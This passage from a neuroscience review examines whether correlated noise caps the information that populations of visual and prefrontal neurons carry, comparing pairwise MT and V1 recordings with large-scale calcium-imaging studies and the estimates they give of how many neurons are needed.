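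Moosavi and colleagues also explain how earlier studies could have found a ceiling where none exists. One established method keeps only a few dimensions of the population's activity before measuring information. When they applied it to simulated neurons with unlimited information, the measured information saturated because the method had discarded the directions with little noise. They also object to fitting the ceiling formula, 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, to recordings of limited size. Both I₀ and ε are unknown, and if I₀ does not grow in proportion to N, a curve with a ceiling can fit data from a population that has none, so a good fit does not prove that a ceiling exists.

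Their conclusion is also an extrapolation, because they estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, and the prediction for larger groups holds only if the same power laws continue. A small amount of stimulus-like noise would barely change the exponents in groups of that size, just as it barely changes pairwise correlations, but it would still impose a ceiling in larger groups. In their simulations, γ was also hard to estimate when its true value was large, which is when a ceiling would occur.

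Information in V1 cannot grow without limit, because the retina supplies only a finite amount. Moosavi and colleagues acknowledge this but leave the limit out of their theory. The remaining disagreement is whether information levels off in populations much smaller than V1. Increasing a population from 20,000 neurons to 500,000 raises its information by about 12% if N95 is 48,000, but more than fivefold if information grows as N^0.52.

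## Recordings from pairs and small groups of neurons

### Single neurons that match the animal

The experimental debate began with *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992), a study from William Newsome's group at Stanford. It compared the responses of single neurons in MT with the monkeys' judgements on the same trials. Three monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. Some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random places, and the monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction of motion. The task was harder when fewer dots moved together. The experimenters matched the size, speed and axis of the motion to each neuron, so that the two possible directions were the neuron's preferred direction and the opposite one.

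To score a neuron, they simulated an observer who sees only its spike counts. The observer compares a count from a trial with preferred motion and a count from a trial with opposite motion, and attributes the larger one to preferred motion. The second count stands in for the response of a partner neuron with the opposite preference. The threshold is the percentage of dots that must move together for 82% of choices to be correct. In one recording, the neuron's threshold was 4.4% and the monkey's was 6.1%. Across 216 neurons, the neuron's threshold was on average 1.19 times the monkey's, and for 109 of them the neuron's performance was statistically indistinguishable from the monkey's. Some neurons did much better than the monkey, including one with a threshold of 4.7% when the monkey's was 13.0%.

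MT contains many such neurons. If a monkey averaged 100 of them and their noise were independent, its threshold should be about a tenth of a single neuron's, provided that d′ rises in proportion to the share of dots moving together. Britten and colleagues saw two possible explanations for why the monkeys' thresholds were not this low. The monkey might rely on a few independent neurons, or on many neurons that share part of their noise. The dots were one possible source of shared noise, because their random positions usually differed from trial to trial. But when the experimenters repeated exactly the same pattern of dots for 56 of the neurons, the thresholds of the neurons and the monkeys did not change.

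### The first estimate of a useful pool

Choosing between the two explanations required recordings from more than one neuron at a time. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used a single electrode to record pairs of neighbouring MT neurons during the same task. The noise correlation averaged 0.12, which is weak, since one neuron's spike count predicts only about 1.4% of the variance in the other's. But if every pair in a pool has this correlation, averaging 100 neurons reduces noise only as much as averaging 7.8 independent ones, and averaging an infinite number only as much as averaging 8.3. Zohary and colleagues concluded that pooling more than roughly 50 to 100 neurons brings little further benefit.

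The previous section showed that a decoder can often avoid such a limit by subtracting the responses of neurons with opposite preferences. This helps less in MT than the average correlation of 0.12 suggests. When Newsome's group later recorded 107 pairs, the noise correlation was about 0.2 for neurons whose preferred directions were within 90 degrees of each other and close to zero for the rest. Subtracting opposing pools cancels only the noise they share. If each pool has an internal correlation of 0.2 and the pools share no noise, the difference between their averages never carries more information than about ten independent neurons. Differences in tuning within each pool could still raise the limit, but an average over pairs does not measure them.

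In the later recordings, each neuron's responsiveness drifted over several minutes, as it might if the monkey grew tired, but the drifts of two neighbours were unrelated on average, so they could not explain the correlation. Nearly all the correlation came from spikes that the two neurons fired within 10 to 100 milliseconds of each other, and it was about as strong before the dots appeared as afterwards. Shared inputs would produce this pattern.

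Shared noise on such a short time scale also limits how fast a signal a population can carry. Mazurek and Shadlen (2002), in *Limits to the temporal fidelity of cortical spike rate signals*, simulated neurons whose firing rate rose and fell in a brief wave, and tested whether an ideal detector could tell the wave from a steady rate. With 100 independent neurons, the detector could distinguish waves of up to 576 cycles per second, and more neurons would have raised this limit. With a noise correlation of 0.2, the limit was about 50 cycles per second regardless of population size.

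### Why the measured correlations differ

Sixteen years after the MT measurement, Ecker, Berens and colleagues (2010) reported an average noise correlation of only about 0.01 in V1 of awake macaques, in *Decorrelated neuronal firing in cortical microcircuits*. They implanted arrays of tetrodes, electrodes with four closely spaced contacts that make it easier to tell neighbouring neurons apart. Correlations were very low even between nearby neurons with similar orientation tuning. *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* (2023) reports average noise correlations of 0.014, 0.024 and 0.026 for three monkeys.

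The table shows what these values would imply if neurons had identical tuning, every pair had the average correlation, and the brain averaged the counts. Under those assumptions, the correlation alone determines the ceiling and the number of neurons needed to approach it.

| Source and area | Average noise correlation | Ceiling, in independent neurons | Neurons needed for 95% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
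| Mazurek and Shadlen, higher value cited for MT | 0.20 | 5 | 76 |
| Zohary and colleagues, MT | 0.12 | 8 | 139 |
| *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, highest of three monkeys | 0.026 | 38 | 712 |
| *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*, lowest of three monkeys | 0.014 | 71 | 1,338 |
| Ecker and colleagues, V1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,881 |

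According to a press release about the tetrode recordings, carried by the German science news service idw, the brain needs fewer neurons than researchers had assumed to process large amounts of data. This is correct for a fixed accuracy, since matching seven independent neurons takes 39 neurons at a correlation of 0.12 and only 8 at 0.01. But at a low correlation, far more neurons also contribute before the returns diminish, which weakens the case that most of a large population is superfluous. Even a correlation of 0.01 would impose a low ceiling on information if all of it lay along f′.

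In a 2011 review, Cohen and Kohn found that most published average correlations lay between about 0.1 and 0.2. They attributed much of the disagreement between studies to differences in firing rate, the time over which spikes were counted, the distance and similarity between neurons, spike sorting and the animal's state. In *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015) separated several of these influences in 22,705 pairs of neurons from V1 of anaesthetised cats. Correlation fell with distance and with difference in tuning, and rose markedly with firing rate. It was also higher among neurons with broad spikes and among those with poorly isolated spikes.

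Poor isolation can raise the measured correlation because an electrode may record several neurons as if they were one. Adding their spike counts averages out their independent noise and leaves the shared part. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.05, the summed counts of two clusters of four neurons will have a correlation of 0.17.

The effect of firing rate on correlation can arise from shared gain, a fluctuation that multiplies the responses of many neurons by the same factor. Suppose this factor varies by 10% from trial to trial, and each neuron's spike count otherwise varies at random with a variance equal to its mean. Two neurons that average 2 spikes each then have a correlation of 0.02, and two that average 20 have a correlation of 0.17. Gain cannot be the whole explanation, because in the later MT recordings the correlation changed little as the stimulus drove the neurons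 to higher or lower rates. Where shared gain does dominate, a high correlation need not mean a low limit on information, because a change in gain scales all responses together, much as a change in contrast would, whereas rotating a line raises some responses and lowers others.

Anaesthesia produces strong shared fluctuations of this kind. *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* notes that most studies that found larger correlations in macaque V1 used anaesthetised animals, in which slow background activity is especially strong. In 2014, Ecker and colleagues also found higher correlations in anaesthetised macaques, and could explain most of the increase by a single fluctuation common to all the neurons. Electrical signals that spread through the tissue can also raise the measured correlations by pushing spikes on several electrodes over the detection threshold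 at the same time.

The monkeys in the MT experiment were awake, though, so anaesthesia does not explain the gap between 0.12 and 0.01. The two experiments differed in brain area, task and electrodes, and none of these differences has been shown to be the cause. A correlation of 0.12 is therefore a poor value to use in estimates for the cortex as a whole.

### Redundancy measured in bits

Directly measuring redundancy in bits, which also counts overlap in tuning, takes a great deal of data. Latham and Roudi point out that ten neurons observed over ten short time bins have about 10³⁰ possible spike patterns, and an experimenter would need the probability of each one. Most direct measurements therefore come from pairs or groups of fewer than a dozen neurons.

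The retina is the best-studied case, because an array of electrodes can record many of its output cells, the ganglion cells, while a film plays on the tissue. Puchalla and colleagues (2005) measured the information that single cells and pairs in the salamander retina carried about artificial and natural films. Cells as far as half a millimetre apart were significantly redundant. The overlap within each nearby pair was only moderate, but every cell overlapped with many neighbours. Extrapolating from pairs to the whole population, they estimated that the population represented visual information about ten times over.

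Weak correlations between pairs of cells can also add up to strong constraints on a group. In 2006, Schneidman and colleagues fitted a model that matched each ganglion cell's firing rate and the correlation between each pair, and assumed nothing else about the group. For groups of ten cells, it captured about 90% of the departure from independence. Although the correlations were weak, a model that treated the ten cells as independent badly mispredicted how often particular patterns occurred. Schneidman argues in his later chapter that correlations this weak can dominate the activity of large populations.

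A separate result from the retina seems at first to contradict this. Nirenberg and colleagues reported in 2001 that a decoder could recover more than 90% of the information in pairs of mouse ganglion cells while ignoring their noise correlations. Latham and Roudi explain the measure behind this finding. It takes the probabilities that a decoder assigns to the possible stimuli when it assumes independent noise, q(s|n), and compares them with the correct ones, p(s|n):

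ΔI = Σₙ p(n) Σₛ p(s|n) log₂[p(s|n)/q(s|n)],

where s is the stimulus and n is the set of spike counts. ΔI is zero when a reader can ignore the noise correlations without any error. It can be zero for two cells that are highly redundant, as it is for two cells with the same tuning and independent noise. The mouse result therefore concerns how a reader may treat the responses, and the salamander result concerns how much the cells repeat one another.

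Noise correlations may matter more in large groups of ganglion cells. Ding, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*, fitted an artificial neural network to recordings of salamander ganglion cells that viewed jittering natural images. They added independent noise to the input and to each layer of the network, which reproduced the noise correlations of the real cells. Noise from cells early in the circuit travelled through the same connections as the signal, as the theory of inherited noise predicts. For many images, the population's response varied most in a direction close to the one that best distinguished small changes in the image, so the noise correlations reduced information. This conclusion applies to the fitted model, which simulated thousands of cells, many more than were recorded. Mahuas and colleagues found that noise correlations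 could also help in the rat retina, depending on the film (see the previous section).

In 2006, Chechik and colleagues compared redundancy among neurons in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay station, with redundancy in the auditory thalamus and primary auditory cortex of cats listening to natural sounds. They measured the redundancy that comes from responding to the same sounds and did not include shared noise. Single neurons in the thalamus and cortex carried somewhat less information about which sound had played than those in the inferior colliculus, mostly because they fired less. Neurons in the inferior colliculus were much more redundant, largely because neurons with similar pitch preferences responded to the same parts of a sound. In the group's earlier study, from 2001, one measure showed the difference in redundancy between midbrain and cortex only in groups of more than ten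 cells.

In the cortex, measured redundancy depends heavily on how the experimenter analyses the neurons' spikes. Reich and colleagues (2001) recorded clusters of up to six neighbouring neurons in monkey V1. The neurons were nearly independent when the analysis kept track of which one fired each spike, but redundant when it added all their spikes together. Adding the spikes caused part of this redundancy by discarding differences between the neurons.

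Narayanan and colleagues (2005) found much more overlap in the motor cortex of rats. They used small groups of neurons to predict whether a rat would succeed in a reaction-time task, and 96% of the neurons contributed redundant information. About 23% of pairs were synergistic, but 99% of groups of eight were redundant. The researchers could remove many neurons from a group without making the prediction much worse. Success or failure amounts to at most one bit, so redundancy has to appear once the neurons' separate contributions add up to more than that. The same neurons might overlap much less in predicting how the rat's paw moved from moment to moment.

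### Barlow's hypothesis and its revision

The auditory measurements tested an idea that Horace Barlow, a British vision scientist, put forward around 1960. Natural signals are highly repetitive. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, and a sound usually resembles itself a few milliseconds earlier. Barlow proposed that each stage of a sensory system recodes its input to remove this repetition, so that fewer active neurons can represent the same scene. A neuron that signals the difference between a point and its surroundings, as many ganglion cells do, fires little in the uniform parts of an image and mainly at the edges.

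The cat recordings fit the hypothesis, since redundancy fell between the midbrain and the cortex, but the salamander retina fits it badly. Compression should be most valuable in the optic nerve, the narrowest channel in the visual system, yet Puchalla and colleagues found that visual information was represented roughly ten times over there.

Barlow revised his idea in 2001, writing that he had been wrong to stress compression and economy in the number of neurons, but right that redundancy matters to the brain. Regularities in sensory input reveal the structure of the world, so a brain needs to detect and use them rather than discard them. Anatomy supports his move away from economy, since the human optic nerve has about a million fibres and V1 has more than a hundred times as many neurons. Schneidman also thinks redundancy reduction does not adequately explain population codes, and proposes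 that they balance how much information they carry against how easily other neurons can learn to read them.

Low redundancy between pairs of cortical neurons also does not imply low redundancy in the cortex as a whole. V1 cannot have more information about an image than arrives through the optic nerve. If V1 has a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibers, and each neuron carries about as much information as a fiber, the amounts carried by individual neurons must add up to far more than the total information in V1. Any two of those neurons may still share very little information.

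### Whether the noise lies in a harmful direction

Experimenters can infer little about a noise correlation's effect from its size unless they also know the slopes of the neurons' tuning curves. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, measured both while two macaques judged depth. The monkeys viewed four patches of random dots through a device that showed each eye a slightly different image, which made the patches appear nearer or farther than the screen. All four patches began at the same depth, chosen from 13 values. After one or two seconds, one patch jumped nearer or farther, and the monkey had to look at it. Because the starting depth varied, the experimenters obtained a whole tuning curve for each recording unit during the task.

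Over ten sessions, a 64-electrode array in V1 recorded 195 usable units, and another in V4, a later visual area, recorded 213. Some were single neurons and others were clusters. To look for stimulus-like noise, Smith and Parker compared the noise correlation of each pair with the product of the two units' slopes. They also separated fast shared fluctuations from slow ones. Within each area, fast correlations, on a scale of 20 to 30 milliseconds, were stronger between units with similar depth preferences. Between V1 and V4, correlations were slower, lasting more than 100 milliseconds, and weaker for units with similar preferences. Smith and Parker suggest that noise need not accumulate from one area to the next, and that combining signals from several areas could reduce its effect.

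Changes in the link between correlation and slope just before the patch jumped also accompanied changes in the monkey's accuracy. This ties the harmful pattern to behaviour more closely than a recording from an anaesthetised animal could, but it does not establish a ceiling on information. Any noise that similarly tuned neurons share tends to follow the product of their slopes, even if a decoder could remove it by using the remaining differences between the neurons. Smith and Parker therefore describe the correlations within each area as potentially limiting.

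Researchers usually judge whether noise correlations help by comparing real data with shuffled data, which is a lenient test. In the first section's table of d′² values, the pair in which only one neuron responds to the angle passes this test, because a noise correlation of 0.5 raises its d′² from 1.00 to 1.33. But that pair's cloud of responses has a variance of 24 along its long axis and 8 along its short one. The same cloud would give a d′² of 2.00 if it were turned so that its short axis lay along the change in the stimulus.

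Livezey and colleagues (2025) applied this stricter comparison to several sets of sensory recordings. They compared the observed noise with artificial noise that kept some of its properties but pointed in other directions. The observed correlations often did better than no correlations but fell far short of the best available arrangement. Some small groups of neurons came close to it, but the proportion that did so fell exponentially with group size. The shortfall remained when the artificial noise was restricted to patterns that a biological circuit could plausibly produce. This may mean that the cortex cannot shape its noise well enough to protect fine discriminations. Livezey and colleagues also raise the possibility that sensory areas mainly build a general model of the world rather than serve discrimination, and that a different arrangement of noise might be best for this purpose.

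### The limits of pairwise measurements

A typical session with the first of Smith and Parker's monkeys had 1,380 trials, which leaves a random error of about 0.03 in the noise correlation of a single pair, even after pooling all the depths. The stimulus-like correlations in the previous section's examples were much smaller, at 0.0025 and 0.0004. Averaging over thousands of pairs reduces the random error but leaves any bias from imperfect spike sorting or from electrical signals common to several electrodes. Real differences between animals are also large by comparison. The average noise correlations for the three monkeys in *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* differ by up to 0.012, about five times the larger example.

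An experimenter cannot build a large population out of separately recorded pairs. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs. If each estimated correlation had an independent error of 0.03, the resulting covariance matrix would have negative variance in some directions, which is impossible for real responses. Linear Fisher information is calculated from the inverse of that matrix, so the result would be meaningless. Recording all thousand neurons on the same trials avoids negative variances and lets the experimenter test a decoder on the whole group.

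## Recordings from hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons

Two-photon calcium imaging lets experimenters record a thousand or more neurons on the same trials. The neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike, and a laser scans the tissue several times a second to measure each cell's brightness. Several laboratories have used this method in mouse visual cortex to test whether information about orientation has an upper limit. One group found that the information leveled off near 1,000 neurons. Another estimated that it takes tens of thousands of neurons to get close to the limit, and a third recorded about 20,000 neurons without seeing a clear limit.

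### A plateau near 1,000 neurons

For *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding* (2020), Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues built a microscope with 16 laser beams that covers four square millimetres of cortex, enough to span mouse V1. They recorded between 1,031 and 2,191 neurons in each of five awake mice. On each trial, a mouse spent two seconds watching full-contrast moving stripes tilted 30 degrees to the left or right of vertical. There were 350 trials with each tilt. Because walking changes how V1 responds, they kept only the 217 to 332 trials per tilt on which the mouse stood still.

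Rumyantsev and colleagues had far fewer trials than neurons. The noise covariance matrix of 1,500 neurons has more than two million entries, too many to determine from a few hundred trials. They avoided this problem by using partial least squares, which searches for the directions in the population's activity that best separate the two stimuli. They kept five directions because adding more made the decoder perform worse on new trials. They used half the trials to find the directions and the other half to measure d′, and repeated this for 100 random subsets of neurons at each population size.

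In trial-shuffled data, (d′)² increased linearly with the number of neurons. In the real data, it fell below that line and reportedly reached a plateau beyond about 1,000 neurons. Five more mice viewed stripes tilted only 6 degrees to either side of vertical, and their curves were noisier but bent in a similar way. With very large populations, d′ would approach about 6 for the wide pair of tilts and about 2.5 for the narrow pair.

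Several checks supported the plateau. A quadratic decoder, which can also use differences in the noise between the two stimuli, extracted little more information in all but one mouse. Information also levelled off when the researchers estimated it with a form of regression that keeps every dimension of the activity. They also simulated populations with no information ceiling, and their method did not falsely detect one, even when all the neurons shared a strong fluctuation.

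These simulations do not fully answer Moosavi and colleagues' objection that keeping only a few dimensions discards information held in directions with little noise (see the theory section). The simulated noise was independent apart from one or two shared patterns, whereas Moosavi and colleagues find a long series of directions in V1 with gradually decreasing noise. A method can handle the simulated noise correctly and still fail on the noise in V1. The regression that keeps every dimension is a better answer, but it was limited to the same few hundred trials.

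### The direction of the limiting noise

The same recordings show which part of the shared noise limits information. In every mouse, the noise variance along two or three directions grew in proportion to the number of neurons, as the theory requires of information-limiting noise. The largest of these fluctuations was about ten times as strong as any other, but it hardly affected d′ because it was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the responses to the two stimuli. The third-largest fluctuation lay closest to that difference and accounted for most of the limit on d′. Rumyantsev and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the noise fluctuations lie in directions that do not limit the signal. The average noise correlation between pairs of neurons, which was 0.06 in their mice, therefore mostly measures noise that does not limit information.

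A decoder that ignored noise correlations did almost as well as the best linear decoder. Theory predicts this result when limiting correlations dominate, because no choice of weights can remove them. An experimenter would also see it with too few trials to learn better weights.

Kafashan and colleagues examined the directions in smaller populations and found that much of the information lay in those with little noise. The change in the average response lay mainly along the noisiest directions, with about 7% of the directions holding 90% of its squared length. The information was spread much more evenly, and collecting 90% of it took 87% of the directions. When they kept only the directions that held 90% of the noise variance, they recovered 59% of the information. Partial least squares does not necessarily lose this much, because it chooses directions by how well they separate the stimuli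 rather than by their variance. In principle one direction is enough, because the weights of the best linear decoder form a single direction that holds all the linear information. But that direction is hard to find from a few hundred trials when much of the information lies in directions with little noise.

In a 2019 preprint, Montijn and colleagues argued that if differential correlations are strong, f′ must lie within the few noisiest directions, and that a few hundred neurons and trials are enough to check this. In V1 recordings from awake monkeys, they found the expected alignment, at a strength consistent with discrimination thresholds of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 degrees, compared with the 1 to 2 degrees that trained monkeys typically manage. The alignment is necessary for strong limiting noise but does not prove it, since in Moosavi and colleagues' account f′ also tends to align with the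 noisy directions and information still grows without limit.

### Extrapolating from a few hundred neurons

Kafashan and colleagues instead recorded fewer neurons and presented each stimulus at least as many times as there were neurons. In 16 sessions with four mice, they recorded 273 to 386 V1 neurons at a time. The mice watched faint stripes (10% contrast) drift for half a second in one of eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart. With this many trials, the researchers could calculate linear Fisher information directly from the covariance matrix and correct the estimate for bias.

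To see how information grows with the number of neurons, the researchers added the recorded neurons one at a time in 10,000 random orders and averaged the results. They then fitted the gain from each added neuron instead of the running total, because the gains are statistically independent. The totals for 300 and 301 neurons come from almost the same data, so treating them as separate measurements would understate the fit's uncertainty.

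A curve with a ceiling fitted the gains better than a straight line for almost all pairs of neighbouring directions. The advantage was slight in the example session, where the curve scored −531.6 and the line −529.3 (lower is better), so the evidence comes from how often the result recurred. On shuffled data, the straight line fitted better. The plot of 1/I against 1/N was almost perfectly straight and met the vertical axis at about 0.023 square radians, which puts the ceiling at about 43 per square radian. An observer of the neurons recorded in the example session could tell two directions apart 80% of the time if they differed by 15 degrees. At the ceiling, a difference of about 10 degrees would be enough for the same accuracy.

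Kafashan and colleagues compared a limited set of models. Besides linear growth and growth toward a ceiling, they tested a model in which the non-limiting part of the information at first grows faster than linearly with N, and it fitted worse. They did not test slower growth, which Moosavi and colleagues propose. Kafashan and colleagues also note that information could in principle start growing linearly again beyond the recorded sizes, and that only recording every neuron in the population could rule this out.

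In two further mice, they showed stripes at both 10% and 25% contrast. The clearer stripes raised the information in the recorded group for most pairs of directions in four sessions, and in three of these the estimated ceiling rose as well. Across all their data, the number of neurons needed for 95% of the ceiling increased only slowly with the ceiling's height:

N95 ≈ 4,524 × I∞^0.28,

with I∞ in units of one per square radian. Tripling the ceiling raises N95 by 36%. Their often-quoted figure of 48,000 neurons comes from this relation. They entered a ceiling high enough for a threshold of 1 degree, which is probably better than any mouse can do, in order to get a cautious upper estimate.

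Bartolo and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern outside the sensory cortex. They recorded more than 500 neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. Each monkey fixed its gaze on a central point until a target appeared on the left or right, then looked at the target. Information about the target's side grew more slowly than the number of neurons. Kafashan and colleagues say the population sizes that Bartolo and colleagues estimated from this growth are comparable to their own.

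The prefrontal result also shows that a ceiling on information can matter little in practice. A standard decoder applied to these recordings reaches a d′ of about 6.8, at which it would mistake left for right about once in 3,000 trials. Any information gained from more neurons would make no noticeable difference to this choice.

### Why 1,000 and tens of thousands are nearly the same estimate

The plateau near 1,000 neurons and an N95 in the tens of thousands seem to conflict, but most of the difference comes from what each group counted. Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted their curves with

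(d′)² = sn/(1 + εn),

where n is the number of neurons and s is the information each would add without limiting noise. This is the scaling law of the theory section in different symbols. Their ε equals c/I∞, or 1/N*. In the theory section, ε stood for the variance of the stimulus-like error, 1/I∞, which is a different quantity with different units.

They state that detecting saturation takes about 2/ε neurons, or 800 to 1,500 in their mice. This is twice the half-saturation size, N*, so a population that large carries two thirds of the ceiling. An N* of 400 to 750 gives an N95 of 7,600 to 14,250. With their average ε of 0.0019, 1,000 neurons carry 66% of the ceiling and 2,000 carry 79%, so the curve is visibly bending at those sizes but still rising.

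Kafashan and colleagues' estimate of 48,000 neurons is higher than their recordings alone imply, because it assumes a threshold of 1 degree. With the I∞ of 43 per square radian that they measured at low contrast, their relation gives an N95 of about 13,000, which is within the range from the larger recordings. This agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different microscopes, contrasts and statistical methods.

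Both estimates still assume the same formula and extend well beyond the data. The largest population that Rumyantsev and colleagues recorded carries about 80% of the estimated maximum information, while the largest in the other study carries about 36% if its N95 is 13,000.

### Twenty thousand neurons and no clear plateau

Stringer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, first in a 2019 preprint and then in a 2021 paper. They imaged 10 to 17 layers of tissue in turn, which let them record an average of 19,665 neurons per mouse in six mice, but they could scan each neuron only about three times a second. The mice could run on a floating ball while stationary gratings appeared at random orientations, each for three quarters of a second.

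Their simplest decoder treated the neurons as independent and had a median error of 2.31 degrees. To find out why it was not more accurate, they divided the neurons into two groups and decoded each separately. The errors of the two groups had a correlation of 0.65, so the neurons shared noise. A linear decoder that could account for this noise had a median error of 1.03 degrees. Since information varies with the inverse square of the error, learning the noise correlations yielded about five times as much information. In the smaller recordings of Rumyantsev and colleagues, learning them added very little.

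The error was still falling as the researchers added neurons and trials. They estimated that it would reach 0.71 degrees with unlimited neurons and 0.38 degrees with unlimited trials, which suggested that having too few trials limited accuracy more than having too few neurons. They had covered the whole circle of orientations with only about 10 trials per degree. In a new experiment with five mice, they therefore showed about 4,000 gratings between 43 and 47 degrees, or 1,000 per degree, and asked a decoder whether each was tilted more or less than 45 degrees.

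The decoder was right 75% of the time for gratings 0.34 degrees from the boundary. This threshold was 0.37 degrees in visual areas beside V1. The published paper extends the recordings to as many as 50,000 neurons and reports a threshold of about 0.35 degrees. The decoder failed when the researchers blocked the laser, so light leaking from the screen into the microscope could not explain its success.

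Even at this precision, information showed no clear sign of levelling off. Stringer and colleagues fitted a formula to the thresholds for different numbers of neurons and trials, and extrapolated to a threshold of about 0.1 degrees with unlimited neurons and trials. Their fit therefore implies a limit, but one very far from those the other groups found.

### Separating shared errors from private ones

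Stringer and colleagues compared two halves of a population to show that errors were shared. Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, turn the comparison into a measurement of the limiting noise. They divide the neurons at random into two halves, train a decoder on each and compare the errors that the decoders make on the same trials. Each error is the sum of a part δ that affects the whole population and a part φ that belongs to one half:

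X₁ = δ + φ₁ and X₂ = δ + φ₂.

If the private parts are independent of each other and of δ, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ equals the variance of δ. Adding neurons shrinks the private parts but not δ, so the variance of δ estimates 1/I∞.

Suppose δ has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and each private part 1.2 degrees. Each half then has an error of 1.3 degrees. Averaging the halves reduces the error only to 0.98 degrees, so an experimenter who took the full decoder's error as the limit would overestimate it by a factor of about two. The covariance between the halves' errors is 0.25 square degrees, and its square root is the correct limit of 0.5 degrees. For a choice between two stimuli, Le and Wei apply the same calculation to each decoder's distance from its decision boundary.

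They applied the method to three kinds of recordings. The first came from the thalamus of moving mice, with 100 to 200 neurons recorded at a time, each of which fires when the head points in a particular direction. The decoding error was still falling at the largest population sizes, but the shared error was stable at about 8.15 degrees across 42 sessions. Models of this system predict a large shared error. In them, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the animal turns, so random drift of the bump looks exactly like a turn of the head.

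In the V1 recordings of Stringer and colleagues, the shared error was much smaller, averaging 0.82 degrees for gratings at angles from the whole circle and about 0.26 degrees for the densely sampled ones. Le and Wei conclude that V1 has limiting noise, but less than either of the smaller studies suggested.

For the prefrontal recordings of Bartolo and colleagues, the method gave limits on d′ of between 10.2 and 13.5 in four sessions, well above the 6.8 that a standard decoder reached but well below the limits that Bartolo and colleagues had extrapolated. If 500 to 850 neurons give a d′ of 6.8 and the limit is about 12, N95 is 20,000 to 34,000 neurons by the scaling law. With every recorded neuron included, the estimated limit from 40 milliseconds of activity was almost as high as that from 300 milliseconds. The shared noise therefore lasted too long to average away over the longer window,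 although that window more than doubled the measured d′ of groups of 25 neurons.

Le and Wei tested their method on simulated populations. With 500 trials per stimulus and a true limit on d′ of 6 or 10, it gave the estimates closest to the true limit. The five-dimensional method of Rumyantsev and colleagues gave values that were too low, though it is meant to measure the information in the recorded neurons, not the limit for an infinite population. Extrapolating as Kafashan and colleagues did gave unstable estimates. With few trials, the split method also underestimated high values of d′. In its assessment of the preprint, the journal eLife called the evidence for the method's robustness incomplete and asked for further tests of bias.

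The V1 results are another reason for the same caution. When Le and Wei cut the densely sampled data to the same number of trials as the full-circle data, the estimated shared error rose to about 0.6 degrees. The noise in the cortex cannot depend on how many trials an analyst keeps, so part of the measured covariance must come from imperfect decoders. The independent-neuron decoder of Stringer and colleagues is an extreme case. Its two halves shared most of their error, but a better decoder removed more than half of that error. Unless the decoders are already the best possible, shared error is therefore closer to an upper bound on the limiting noise than to a measurement of it.

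### What could explain the difference in precision

The studies report precision in different ways, so the table converts their results to the standard deviation of an estimate of orientation or direction. The conversion assumes bell-shaped errors and, where necessary, divides the separation of the two stimuli by d′.

| Recording | Stimuli compared | Error with the neurons recorded (degrees) | Error at the estimated ceiling (degrees) |
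|---|---|---|---|
| Kafashan and colleagues, about 330 neurons | 45 degrees apart, 10% contrast | 13 | 8.7 |
| Rumyantsev and colleagues, 1,000 to 2,000 neurons | 60 degrees apart, full contrast | not converted | 10 |
| Rumyantsev and colleagues, further mice | 12 degrees apart, full contrast | not converted | 4.8 |
| Stringer and colleagues, about 20,000 neurons | within 2 degrees of a boundary | 0.50 | 0.15 |
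| The same recordings, analysed by Le and Wei | within 2 degrees of a boundary | not converted | 0.26 |

Low contrast cannot account for the gap, because Rumyantsev and colleagues used full contrast. When Stringer and colleagues tested drifting gratings at 5% contrast, the threshold rose to 1.86 degrees, compared with 1.06 degrees for their standard gratings at the same density of trials.

**Coarse and fine discrimination.** Comparing stimuli that are far apart makes a population look less precise per degree. Once two gratings drive almost separate groups of neurons, moving them further apart adds almost nothing to the difference in the responses. Stringer and colleagues found that the average tuning curve falls to half its height 14 degrees from its peak. With bell-shaped curves of this width and equal noise in all directions, comparing gratings 60 degrees apart gives 40% of the precision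 per degree of a very fine comparison, rising to 52% at 45 degrees and 94% at 12 degrees. This rough correction brings the three ceilings in the first rows of the table to between 4.0 and 4.6 degrees. It explains why those rows differ, but the corrected ceilings are still roughly nine times the 0.50 degrees that Stringer and colleagues measured.

If the scaling law and the fitted ε are right, going from 1,000 to 20,000 neurons would reduce the error by less than 20%, so the number of neurons explains little of the difference in error between the experiments. Even with fully independent noise, 20,000 neurons like those in the narrow-angle experiment would have reached an error of about 0.74 degrees. The neurons recorded by Stringer and colleagues must therefore have supplied more than twice as much information each, on average. One possible reason is that Stringer and colleagues averaged about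 a second of activity, whereas the d′ values in the table come from about a quarter of a second. Rumyantsev and colleagues found that d′ rose when they summed activity over the whole trial.

Some evidence suggests that the scaling law itself fails between these sizes. When Le and Wei reduced the recordings of Stringer and colleagues to the smaller cell counts of the earlier studies, the estimated shared error rose to about 4 degrees, close to the corrected values above. It was near 1 degree when they kept at least a tenth of the neurons. Limits estimated from small populations may therefore depend partly on how many neurons were included.

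The number of trials had a large effect in the one dataset where the researchers could vary it widely. With 10 trials per degree, the threshold for the densely sampled gratings was about 2 degrees, six times as high as with 1,000 trials per degree. Rumyantsev and colleagues had 122 to 167 trials for each tilt in the narrow-angle experiment, and used half of them to fit the decoder. In the wide-angle experiment, which had about twice as many trials, d′ hardly changed as they included more of them. But a decoder's performance can appear to level off even when it would need thousands of trials to find the directions with little noise. The straight line in the shuffled data doesn't rule this out, because without noise correlations the decoder has only the average responses to learn, which takes much less data.

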